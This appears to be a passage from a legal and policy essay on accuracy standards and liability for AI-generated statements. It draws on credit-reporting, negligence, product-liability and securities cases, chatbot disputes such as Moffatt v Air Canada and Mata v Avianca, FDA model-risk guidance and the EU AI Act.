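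This is in effect a decision-relative test, although courts do not normally set out the calculation this way. It applies to the company's care, so a false entry remains inaccurate even if the company was careful enough.

Companies have also defended misleading entries by arguing that they were literally true. In *Koropoulos v. Credit Bureau* (1984), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument that technical accuracy is always enough. In *Pinner v. Schmidt* (1986), for example, Pinner's credit report carried the note "litigation pending" next to his account with a paint company. Pinner was suing the company, but a lender could easily think that the company was suing him over an unpaid bill.

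The appeals court that decided Pinner's case later stated the rule as a test in *Sepulvado v. CSC Credit Services* (1998). An entry is inaccurate if it is "patently incorrect", or if it is misleading in a way and to an extent that can be expected to harm credit decisions. Other appeals courts have adopted similar tests. This rule goes further than Nowak because whether a true entry counts as inaccurate can depend on the decision it is likely to affect. "Litigation pending" might be harmless in a list of court cases, but it is inaccurate in a report that a lender uses to judge whether someone pays their debts.

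Courts apply the test with a reasonable reader in mind. In *Erickson v. First Advantage Background Services* (2020), a man volunteered to coach in a children's baseball league, and his background check found a registered sex offender with the same name. The report included a warning that the match was based on the name alone and that the league should check further before acting on it. The appeals court held that the report would not mislead a reasonable user. A caveat can therefore make a report accurate if it is specific enough for the reader to act on. A general notice that a chatbot may make mistakes is much less useful to a reader because it does not identify the doubtful statement.

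### An alert that nobody received

Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011. The dealer ran a credit check, and the report from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, flagged him as a potential match for someone on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car. Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of everyone who had received a similar mailing about an alert.

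The class had 8,185 members. TransUnion sent the reports of 1,853 of them to potential creditors during the seven months the case covered. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but there was no evidence that TransUnion sent it to any creditor in that time.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose alerts had been sent out had standing to seek damages over TransUnion's procedures. Standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, requires a concrete harm. The majority compared an unsent alert to an insulting letter that its author keeps in a desk drawer. TransUnion argued that "potential match" was not technically false, but the majority thought that being labelled a potential terrorist did much the same kind of harm as being labelled a terrorist.

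The dissenters thought the risk to the other 6,332 class members was real. Justice Kagan asked why it was so speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. Her question has some force, since the company sent out reports on nearly a quarter of the class in only seven months.

The unsent alerts in Ramirez were still inaccurate after the ruling, which concerned who could sue for damages in federal court. Regulators can still act against careless procedures, and state courts have their own rules on standing. But much of the FCRA's enforcement comes from private lawsuits, so in practice an error costs a company far less if no outsider receives it.

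### Scores for job applicants

The FCRA has always covered background checks for employers. Lawyers and officials have tried to extend that coverage to software that scores job applicants. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published guidance under which scores that outside companies produce for hiring decisions could count as consumer reports. The bureau withdrew it in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the withdrawal did not change the act.

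In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI in a California state court. Eightfold's software helps large employers rank candidates. The applicants allege that the company gathers information about candidates and scores each one's fit for a job from zero to five, without giving them the notice and the chance to correct errors that the FCRA requires. Eightfold denies collecting data the way they describe and says it uses information from candidates and its customers.

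Whether the act applies depends largely on whether Eightfold assembles or evaluates information for employers, as a credit bureau does, or only supplies a tool that employers run on their own data. If it does apply, the accuracy of a score is hard to judge. A score of two out of five is a prediction, and an employer who rejects the applicant will never learn how she would have done in the job. She could more easily show that the score relied on a false fact, such as a record wrongly saying she has no degree. She might also argue that the score misled the employer by looking more reliable than it was. A similar argument worked for Pinner.

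### The same false sentence under both laws

Suppose a company uses a language model to summarise a loan applicant's financial records for a lender, and the summary falsely states that she missed three payments last year.

Under the GDPR, the company and perhaps the lender hold inaccurate personal data as soon as they store the summary for the purpose of assessing her. She can have the sentence corrected even if nobody has read it. But in *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that a person can get compensation for a breach of the GDPR only if they suffered actual damage. So the GDPR differs most from *Ramirez* on correcting records, and much less on damages.

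Under the FCRA, the sentence is incorrect, and the company is liable if it failed to use reasonable procedures. But if the company's own reviewer deletes the sentence before the summary goes out, the applicant appears to have no claim for damages in federal court under Ramirez. If the lender's reviewer catches it instead, the false sentence has already reached a potential creditor. Two processes that leave the same errors after review can therefore carry different legal risks, depending on whether the reviewer works for the company or the lender.

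The FCRA would not normally apply if a benefits agency wrote the summary in-house for its own decision, because the agency is not supplying a report to anyone else. The GDPR would apply if the agency were in the EU.

The two laws also differ on errors that favour the applicant. A summary might list three of her loans correctly but omit a fourth, making her look safer than she is. The record is then incomplete for the purpose of assessing her debts, and under the GDPR the lender should want it fixed. The American rule on misleading entries is meant to protect consumers from adverse decisions, and she has no reason to sue over a decision in her favour. A lender calculating the cost of its own errors would also include the loss from a bad loan.

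Under the GDPR test, a false sentence can count as accurate and be worth keeping. The company might store a sample of faulty summaries to measure how often its model makes mistakes. By the reasoning in Nowak, the sentence about missed payments would then be an accurate record of what the model wrote, and correcting it would spoil the measurement. The sentence would be inaccurate again if someone copied it into the applicant's loan file.

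## Liability for false statements and unfit products

The GDPR and the FCRA cover information about people. Someone who loses money because of another kind of false statement, such as an error in a company's accounts, usually has to sue under private law. English and American judges have tended to ask what the speaker knew about how the listener would use the statement. For products, liability depends on what the seller knew about the buyer's needs, or on how safe the public can expect the product to be.

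### A reference "without responsibility"

In 1958 the advertising agency Hedley Byrne was considering work for a manufacturer, Easipower, and would have to bear the cost if Easipower could not pay. Hedley Byrne's bank telephoned Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, and asked whether Easipower was good for a contract of £8,000 to £9,000. Heller replied that Easipower was "considered good for its normal business engagements", according to its note of the call, which Campbell reproduces in *The Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller*. Easipower soon went into liquidation.

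Before *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), English law had rarely compensated people for a careless statement unless they had a contract with the speaker. In that case the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, recognised a wider duty. According to the headnote, which Designing Buildings reprints in *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd*, people who give information in the course of business must take care if they should realise that somebody is trusting their skill or judgement, unless they make clear that they do not accept responsibility.

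Heller had given its reference "without responsibility", so Hedley Byrne lost. Heller knew roughly how much money depended on its answer, but that did not override the disclaimer. Campbell argues that Heller was not careless anyway. Disclaimers have been less effective since Parliament passed the Unfair Contract Terms Act in 1977. In *Smith v Eric S. Bush* (1990), the Lords used the Act to strike down disclaimers against home buyers who had relied on valuations that surveyors prepared for their mortgage lenders.

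### Accounts for one purpose and a takeover for another

Caparo Industries bought shares in the electronics company Fidelity and then took it over, relying on accounts that Touche Ross had audited. Caparo alleged that the reported profit of about £1.3 million should have been a loss of more than £400,000. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords assumed that the auditors had been careless but still held that they owed Caparo no duty of care.

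The law requires an audit so that shareholders as a body can supervise the directors. Caparo had used the accounts for a different purpose, to decide whether to buy shares. The leading judge, Lord Bridge, said a duty arises when the speaker knows that a statement will reach a particular person or group in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that the recipient will very likely rely on it. A prospectus inviting people to invest would meet this test. Caparo also argued that Fidelity was an obvious takeover target, so the auditors should have expected a bidder to read the accounts. Lord Bridge was willing to assume that a bid was highly probable, but said this did not help Caparo.

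He relied on Lord Justice Denning's 1951 dissent in a case where an investor had put £2,000 into a company after seeing its accounts and another £200 after working there for two months. Denning would have held the accountants liable for the £2,000, because they knew the accounts were for that investment, but not for the £200.

Whether anyone owes a duty therefore depends on purpose, and a court settles that before it considers how much care was needed. In *Caparo*, the prospect of huge losses was a reason not to make the auditors liable to investors, whereas under a decision-relative standard it is a reason to take more care. Lord Bridge repeated the American judge Benjamin Cardozo's warning about "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

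### Which losses belong to the statement

Even a speaker who owes a duty may not have to pay for everything that follows from a mistake. In the UK Supreme Court's *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), accountants had wrongly told a small lender that it could use hedge accounting, which hid swings in the value of the interest rate swaps the lender had bought to protect its mortgage business. When the accountants discovered the mistake in 2013, the lender turned out to have too little capital and paid more than £32 million to get out of the swaps.

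The court asked what risk the advice was meant to guard against, and whether the loss came from that risk. The lender had wanted to know whether the accounting method would let it run its business within the capital rules, so the accountants were responsible for the cost of leaving the swaps. The court halved the damages because the lender had been too ambitious in matching swaps to mortgages. Earlier cases had separated "advice" from "information" and imposed wider liability for advice. Hargreaves (2026), in *Case review*, calls the judgment a watershed because it replaced those rigid categories with a test of purpose.

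The court decided *Khan v Meadows* on the same day. A woman had asked her doctors whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and they wrongly led her to believe she did not. Her son was born with haemophilia and unrelated autism. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the haemophilia. The parties agreed that the haemophilia alone would cost £1.4 million and both conditions together £9 million. The court awarded £1.4 million because she had consulted her doctors only about haemophilia.

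An error cost includes the whole loss, so anyone who takes error costs from damages awards will underestimate some of them. In *Khan* the award was less than a sixth of the agreed cost.

### The American rule

The nearest American equivalent is section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a case-law summary that many state courts follow. It applies to people who carelessly supply false information in the course of business to guide others in their business transactions. They are liable only to the person or limited group they meant to guide, or knew that their client meant to guide, and only for the transaction they had in mind or a substantially similar one.

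*Economic Harm*, a chapter of a law casebook, gives examples of an accountant whose client wants a $50,000 loan. If the client names Bank B as the lender but then borrows from Bank A, the accountant owes Bank A no duty. If the client says only that it will approach some bank, the accountant owes a duty to whichever bank lends. But if Bank B buys a $250,000 stake in the client instead of making the loan, the accountant owes it no duty, even though the bank is the expected reader and has five times as much at risk.

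In *Nycal v. KPMG* (1998), a Massachusetts court found, much as in *Caparo*, that the auditor owed the investor no duty. Nycal had paid $16 million in cash and $18 million in its own stock for about 35% of a company that later went bankrupt. It said it had relied on KPMG's audit report, but KPMG first heard of the deal a few days before it closed. The court added that accountants could not escape liability by deliberately disregarding what they would otherwise have known about the report's use.

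Where a duty does exist, the official comment on section 552 comes very close to a decision-relative standard. It describes the care required as a "relative standard", which depends on the use of the information "weighed against the magnitude and probability of loss". The comment also explains why the speaker must know the use, since a speaker who didn't know it can hardly have agreed to meet a standard that depends on it.

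Section 552 does not cover many decisions that matter to individuals. In *Allen v. Steele* (2011), the Colorado Supreme Court held that a first consultation with a lawyer about a possible lawsuit was not guidance in a business transaction. A claimant who misses a benefit because of a wrong answer might face the same objection. The Restatement has a separate, broader rule for careless information that leads to physical injury.

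A general-purpose chatbot is hard to place. An auditor's report goes to readers the auditor may never hear of, while Heller answered one caller's question. A chatbot also answers one user, who may have stated exactly what the answer is for, but usually no employee of the provider reads it. If a court treated the provider as knowing whatever users type, the provider could owe duties to millions of people for all kinds of decisions. Otherwise, it might owe less than a bank clerk who took the same question by telephone. Wilful ignorance could matter here, since providers can study how people use their models.

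### What the buyer must tell the seller

Sales law can be stricter than the law on careless statements, because a seller may be liable for unsuitable goods despite having taken every care. Under section 2-315 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose arises when two conditions are met:

- The seller has reason to know the purpose for which the buyer needs the goods.
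- The seller has reason to know that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgement to choose suitable ones.

The buyer must also rely on the seller. The code's official comment gives the example of shoes, which people usually use for walking on ordinary ground, though a seller may know that a customer wants a pair for climbing mountains. The UK's Sale of Goods Act 1979 has a similar rule for a buyer who makes a purpose known "expressly or by implication". The buyer needs to explain the purpose only if it is unusual. In *Griffiths v Peter Conway* (1939), a woman with abnormally sensitive skin developed dermatitis from a tweed coat and lost her case because she had not told the shop about her skin.

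The English case *St Albans v ICL* (1996) applied this idea to software used for a public decision. A council used ICL's program to count the residents liable for a local tax. The program overstated the number by 2,966, or about 3%, so the council set the tax too low and also paid too much to the county council. The Court of Appeal held ICL liable. One of the judges, Sir Iain Glidewell, thought that a disk containing a program counted as goods but the program alone did not. In either case, he would have implied a contract term that the program be reasonably fit for its purpose.

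It is still unclear whether the rules on goods cover AI. American courts have often applied the commercial code to packaged software, but less consistently to software used over the internet, which can look more like a service. A service supplier normally promises only reasonable care and skill. The code also lets sellers exclude the fitness warranty, and software providers commonly do. EU consumers have firmer rights under a 2019 directive, which requires digital content and services to be fit for any particular purpose that the consumer made known before the contract and the trader accepted.

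The benefits agency in the earlier example would benefit from writing the purpose of the summaries into the contract. If the supplier agrees to provide summaries suitable for deciding disability claims, a model that regularly omits disabilities is plainly unfit, though a few misspelt street names probably would not make it so. Neither the "reasonably fit" standard nor the ICO's guidance sets a numerical limit, so the contract should state one for serious errors.

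### Safety under the new EU directive

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to the European Parliament's summary, it applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Member states must first write it into national law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

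A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive's introductory text rejects "fitness for use" as the test. Courts should consider what the public at large can expect, given the product's intended purpose, its users and its reasonably foreseeable use, which can include some misuse. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be responsible for a reasonably foreseeable use, whereas in *Caparo* even a highly probable use was not enough to create a duty.

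Expectations of safety also depend on the stakes, and are particularly high for products such as life-sustaining medical devices. If a product exists to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm does, a court must take into account any failure to prevent it. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival model's higher accuracy score would not prove a defect.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, although other laws may cover them. The directive would therefore not normally cover a wrongly refused benefit or loan. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its clients to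 bear the losses from its AI agent, and the directive does not cover these financial losses.

False statements pose a further difficulty because the directive, following an earlier ruling, does not treat information as a product. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader injured her foot. The CJEU held that the newspaper was not a defective product. It is uncertain whether the same advice from a chatbot would be treated the same way. The manufacturer could argue that the advice was information, while the injured user could argue that the software malfunctioned in producing it. The user's argument seems stronger if the software is made to calculate insulin doses, because a product that gives unsafe doses has failed at its function.

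The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the EU's AI Act was enough.

### When a false statement is material

American securities law takes consequences into account in another way. A company that misleads investors is liable for fraud only if the misstatement is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The investor must also show that the company meant to mislead or was reckless.

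In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the company Basic had falsely denied three times in public that it was in merger talks. Shareholders who sold before the merger was announced missed the higher price. Some lower courts had held that talks became material only once the two companies agreed on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected this rule, even though it was easy to apply. It said the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both the probability that the event will happen and its likely magnitude for the company.

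Suppose a company falsely denies being in takeover talks. The talks have a 10% chance of success, and a takeover would raise its share price by 50%, so the expected effect is 5% of the share price, which most investors would care about. Now suppose it denies, just as falsely, talks to sell a warehouse that also have a 10% chance of success, but the sale would raise the share price by only 0.1%. The expected effect is then 0.01%. The Supreme Court set no numerical threshold, and courts do not have to calculate materiality this way, but the example shows why an unlikely event can still be material.

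A reasonable investor is a typical reader, so the company does not need to know what each shareholder plans to do. An AI provider could use the same method for a product with a fairly definite audience. It would be much harder to describe the reasonable reader of a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

### Who relied on the chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. According to a page on the same website, they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

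In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate and not misleading. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 instead of C$979.48 and received the difference, C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

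*Caparo* would not have barred the claim, since the chatbot was there to answer customers' questions and Moffatt relied on its answer when buying a ticket. The tribunal did not say that the required care rose with the stakes, but the damages did depend on the loss, which gives a company a reason to be more careful about answers that could cost customers a lot.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a user's claim against the provider of a chatbot that had given a false campus location. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that the user was checking university details for a sibling's application, and that the chatbot insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that an AI system is not a legal person, so the chatbot's promise did not bind the provider (Cai, *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*).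 It also treated the output as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault and actual harm, according to the news site Sixth Tone.

The user proved neither. The lawyers Song and Wang explain that the provider had done enough by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users about mistakes. This version of the duty depends on what other companies do rather than directly on what the user stands to lose. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, notes that the judgment is final because neither side appealed.

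In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI*, nobody relied on the false answer. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings, and that Walters had shown neither negligence nor damage. The court did not accept that releasing a model capable of such an error was negligent in itself.

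German courts can prohibit a false statement without proof of carelessness or financial loss. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok generated the false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated xAI as responsible for the claim, and Campact did not have to show that a donor had relied on it. This remedy resembles a uniform standard for false factual claims about others, but it only prohibits repetition, and a claim for damages would normally require more proof.

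### Citations that do not exist

Courts are much less tolerant when lawyers file invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a brief that cited six nonexistent cases. According to *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다* (정, 2026), a Korean column on legal risk, the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, accepted its answer that they were, and never opened a legal database. The New York court imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

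American federal rules require whoever signs a filing to make an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances". In practice, this means at least reading every case cited. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. It fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated.

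The English High Court considered two such cases together in June 2025. One concerned housing for a homeless man, and the other an £89.4 million claim against a bank. The court applied the same duty to check AI research against authoritative sources in both cases, and did not suggest that a lawyer in a smaller case could check less.

Requiring lawyers to check every citation seems reasonable because confirming that a case exists takes so little time. Suppose a check costs $10 of a lawyer's time and 2% of a chatbot's citations are invented. Checking is worthwhile if an undetected fake does more than $500 of damage on average, and the time a judge and the opposing lawyers spend searching for the case could easily cost that much. Under these invented but modest assumptions, a decision-relative standard would also require the lawyer to check every citation.

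An invented reference can also cost its author money, even if it changes no decision. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of its fee for a government report on automated welfare penalties after readers found invented sources in it. The firm removed 14 of the report's 141 references, but the recommendations stayed the same. The client was paying partly for evidence it could trust without repeating the research.

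The Korean column recommends checking everything in documents that go outside a company, support a decision or settle someone's rights, but only a sample in internal background notes. Under this rule, every citation in a court filing still gets checked. Confirming that a cited case supports the argument takes longer than confirming that the case exists, and a lawyer can reasonably spend more of that time on the two or three cases that might decide the outcome.

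## Regulators that match the evidence to the decision

A false statement has usually already caused harm by the time a court decides how careful someone should have been. Regulators can ask for evidence that an AI system is accurate before anyone relies on it, and for more evidence when the decision is more serious. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has developed this approach in some detail.

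### Seven steps for AI in drug decisions

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for drug companies and others who use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover AI used to discover drugs. It also excludes AI that only saves effort, for example by drafting a submission, as long as this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. The guidance therefore probably covers a language model that processes reports of side effects for a safety analysis, but not one that tidies the prose of a report.

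The FDA wants companies to establish a model's credibility, which it defines as trust in the model's performance for a particular context of use, based on evidence they have collected. The context of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering a specific question. A model can therefore be credible for one question and not for another, whatever its general accuracy score. The process has seven steps:

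1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will bear on the answer.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. It combines two ratings and rises with either. Model influence is how much the model contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. The FDA took these ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

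The rating from step 3 determines how demanding the later steps are. The FDA may ask for very little information about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may ask for everything on a long list, including where the training data came from, how the company kept the test data separate, and how often the model makes each kind of error. The company should also set stricter performance criteria for a high-risk model. If the model stays in use, as it might in a factory, the company should keep monitoring it, since performance can change when new data differ from the training data.

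### Trial participants and vials

The FDA works through two invented examples. In one, a drug called Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but the results showed that some were at low risk. For a new trial, the company proposes using an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Participants the model classes as low-risk would go home after their dose.

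The model's output alone determines which participants do not need to stay, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction in a place without proper treatment, so the decision consequence is also high. Because both are high, the model risk is high.

Drug B is an injectable drug that comes in vials holding several doses. The manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images. If a vial holds too little, a nurse may be unable to draw the labelled amount, or may combine vials to make up a dose, and either could lead to a medication error. The FDA again rates the consequence as high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials before releasing a batch, so the AI's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

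Both examples stop at step 3, so the FDA does not say how many people the first model may wrongly send home. Whoever chooses that number also decides how much evidence the company needs. Suppose the company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the people sent home would have the reaction. Even if nobody in the low-risk group of its test data had the reaction, that group would need about 300 people. For a limit of 0.1%, it would need about 3,000, which is more than most drug trials enrol.

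### Why the consequence rating ignores the model

In a footnote, the FDA tells companies to rate the decision consequence by looking only at the question, without considering how they will use the model. The manufacturer of Drug B therefore cannot use the fact that somebody will test a sample as a reason to rate the consequence of a wrong volume as low. The sample test already lowers the influence rating and should not count twice.

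This separation makes sense under the decision threshold described earlier, where *H* is the loss from acting on a false claim. A reviewer, if competent, reduces the chance that somebody acts on the false claim, but does not change *H*.

The same footnote recommends considering how severe a bad outcome would be and how likely a wrong decision is to lead to it. For Drug A, this means asking how often people in the relevant group have the reaction and how dangerous it is outside a hospital.

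### Still a draft

The guidance came out nearly two years ago, and the FDA does not appear to have finalized it. In mid-2026, the FDA drug centre's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* lists it as "still pending finalization". A final version would not bind companies either, because FDA guidance normally consists of recommendations.

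*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that some of the people behind the agency's AI plans have left, including the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as its contact at the drug centre, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority. The general approach seems to have survived so far. In January 2026 the agency and its European counterpart released ten shared principles for AI in drug development, including a clear context of use and a risk-based approach (FDA, 2026).

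### An "appropriate level of accuracy" in the EU

The EU's AI Act is binding law and covers many more kinds of decision. It classifies AI systems largely by what people use them for. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, high-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and scoring people for credit. Deciding who is eligible for public benefits is also high-risk. A chatbot that helps a student revise is not high-risk, but a system built on the same model to decide benefit claims would be. If a benefits agency used a general-purpose chatbot to decide claims, the agency would take on the legal duties of a provider.

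Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page, which reproduces part of the Act's introductory text, links the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies, including in advertising as well as the manual. This partly closes the loophole that worried supporters of a uniform standard, because a provider cannot easily market a product for benefit decisions and then call it an experiment in the small print.

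The Act also requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance and that suit its intended purpose. They must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page explains. The Act sets no numerical thresholds, so providers have to choose their own.

The declared figures might not help the benefits agency much in choosing between models A and B. If the providers declared only the share of summaries without any error, the agency would still not know that A causes more claimants to lose their payments. The agency could argue that this share is not a "relevant" metric for a benefit decision. That seems a reasonable reading of the Act, but no court has confirmed it. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly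 define accuracy. The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, gives its own reading of the article, in which whether a threshold suits the intended use has no simple yes or no answer and needs a contextual assessment.

### Technical standards and a later start

European standards bodies are supposed to fill in some of this detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially adopted for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. When the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, it told the standards bodies to treat accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and statistical accuracy as only one possible measure of that. It also asked for methods of measuring and declaring accuracy, tailored to particular kinds of system where justified. Separately, the Act's *Article 15*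 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. They published one standard that month, on how providers should manage quality. The others, including any on accuracy, were still in development.

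The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and moved the start date for high-risk uses such as credit and employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Article 15 therefore does not yet bind sellers of credit-scoring systems.

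Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mostly gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act's demands on high-risk systems are too heavy and would have liked the EU to use the package to reduce them. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could make a similar complaint, because the package did not settle what level of accuracy is appropriate.

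### High-impact AI in US agencies

US federal agencies have separate rules for the AI they use themselves. The FDA, for example, has a language model called Elsa that helps its staff write and summarise reports. Bilodeau cites a finding that the agency's reported AI uses rose 148% between 2024 and 2025.

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This covers decisions about access to government services, so a model that decides benefit claims would normally qualify. It can still qualify if an official signs the decision, because the output can still be a principal basis for what the official decides.

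Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must test a system before deploying it, in a way that reflects its real-world use, and write an assessment of its likely effects. After deployment they must monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal. An agency that cannot do this must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement. The officer can do so if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.

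(Agencies now use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", under an executive order that FDA (2026) cites on its own website, so newer documents may describe the same systems under a different name.)

The memorandum has only two categories, high-impact and everything else. It lists what agencies must do but does not set a maximum error rate. The right to appeal is useful because it can reduce the harm from errors that testing missed. But a claimant can only appeal an error she knows about, and she may never see the summary that left out her disability.

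### Coarse ratings and interested raters

The FDA's two examples also show how little the ratings distinguish. A participant who might die at home and a nurse who cannot draw a full dose from a vial both get a "high" consequence. Few people would think the two cases equally serious, though a wrong volume can be dangerous, depending on the drug. If one loss is ten times as large as the other, the ratings don't reflect this, and the examples differ only in how much other evidence there is.

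This may not matter much if the rating is only a starting point for discussion. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it early, and its staff can ask for more evidence when they think a particular "high" is worse than most. A coarse scale is also easier to agree on than a dollar figure. This would matter more if someone used the ratings alone to decide how much testing was enough.

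The people who make the ratings often have an interest in the result. A drug company saves time and money if its model gets a lower rating. The FDA describes the assessment as expert judgement among companies, other interested parties and its own staff, so somebody outside the company can object. Under the AI Act, providers write the intended purpose and choose the metrics and thresholds. For most high-risk uses, including credit and benefits, they also assess their own compliance without an outside body. A US agency decides whether its own system is high-impact, and its own officer grants the waivers.

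A provider usually knows its model best, so regulators would find it hard to leave the provider out. It knows less about the stakes, which fall mostly on patients, borrowers and claimants. Whether anyone can estimate those stakes accurately in advance is a separate question.

A context of use is also easier to define for some systems than for others. The model for Drug A sorts people into two groups, but a chatbot has no single purpose, so the GDPR's accuracy test is also hard to apply to it. The FDA may take a different route for medical devices that use generative AI. It is asking for comments on a "competency-based approach", according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

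### Checks that lower the rating

The manufacturer of Drug B gets a lower risk rating because it tests a sample of vials. Whether that rating is justified depends on the kind of error. Suppose a batch has 10,000 vials and the manufacturer measures 20 of them. If the AI has a systematic fault and passes 1,000 underfilled vials, the sample will include at least one of them about 88% of the time. If it passes only 50, the sample will include at least one about 10% of the time. The test is therefore likely to catch large failures but miss scattered errors, yet the FDA's example lowers the risk rating without mentioning the sample size.

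The manufacturer would have tested the sample anyway, so adding an AI that looks at every vial probably makes the process safer. But the sample test isn't much evidence that the AI catches isolated bad vials, and catching those is a large part of the reason for inspecting every vial.

The same problem arises when the check is a person. At step 7, a company whose model has not proved credible enough for its risk can add other evidence, which reduces the model's influence and so lowers the standard the model has to meet. For example, if a doctor reviews every participant the model would send home, the model no longer decides alone. This is sensible if the doctor catches the model's mistakes. But people sometimes accept a machine's output without enough checking, and if the doctor approves nearly everything, the model's risk rating falls while the participants are no safer.

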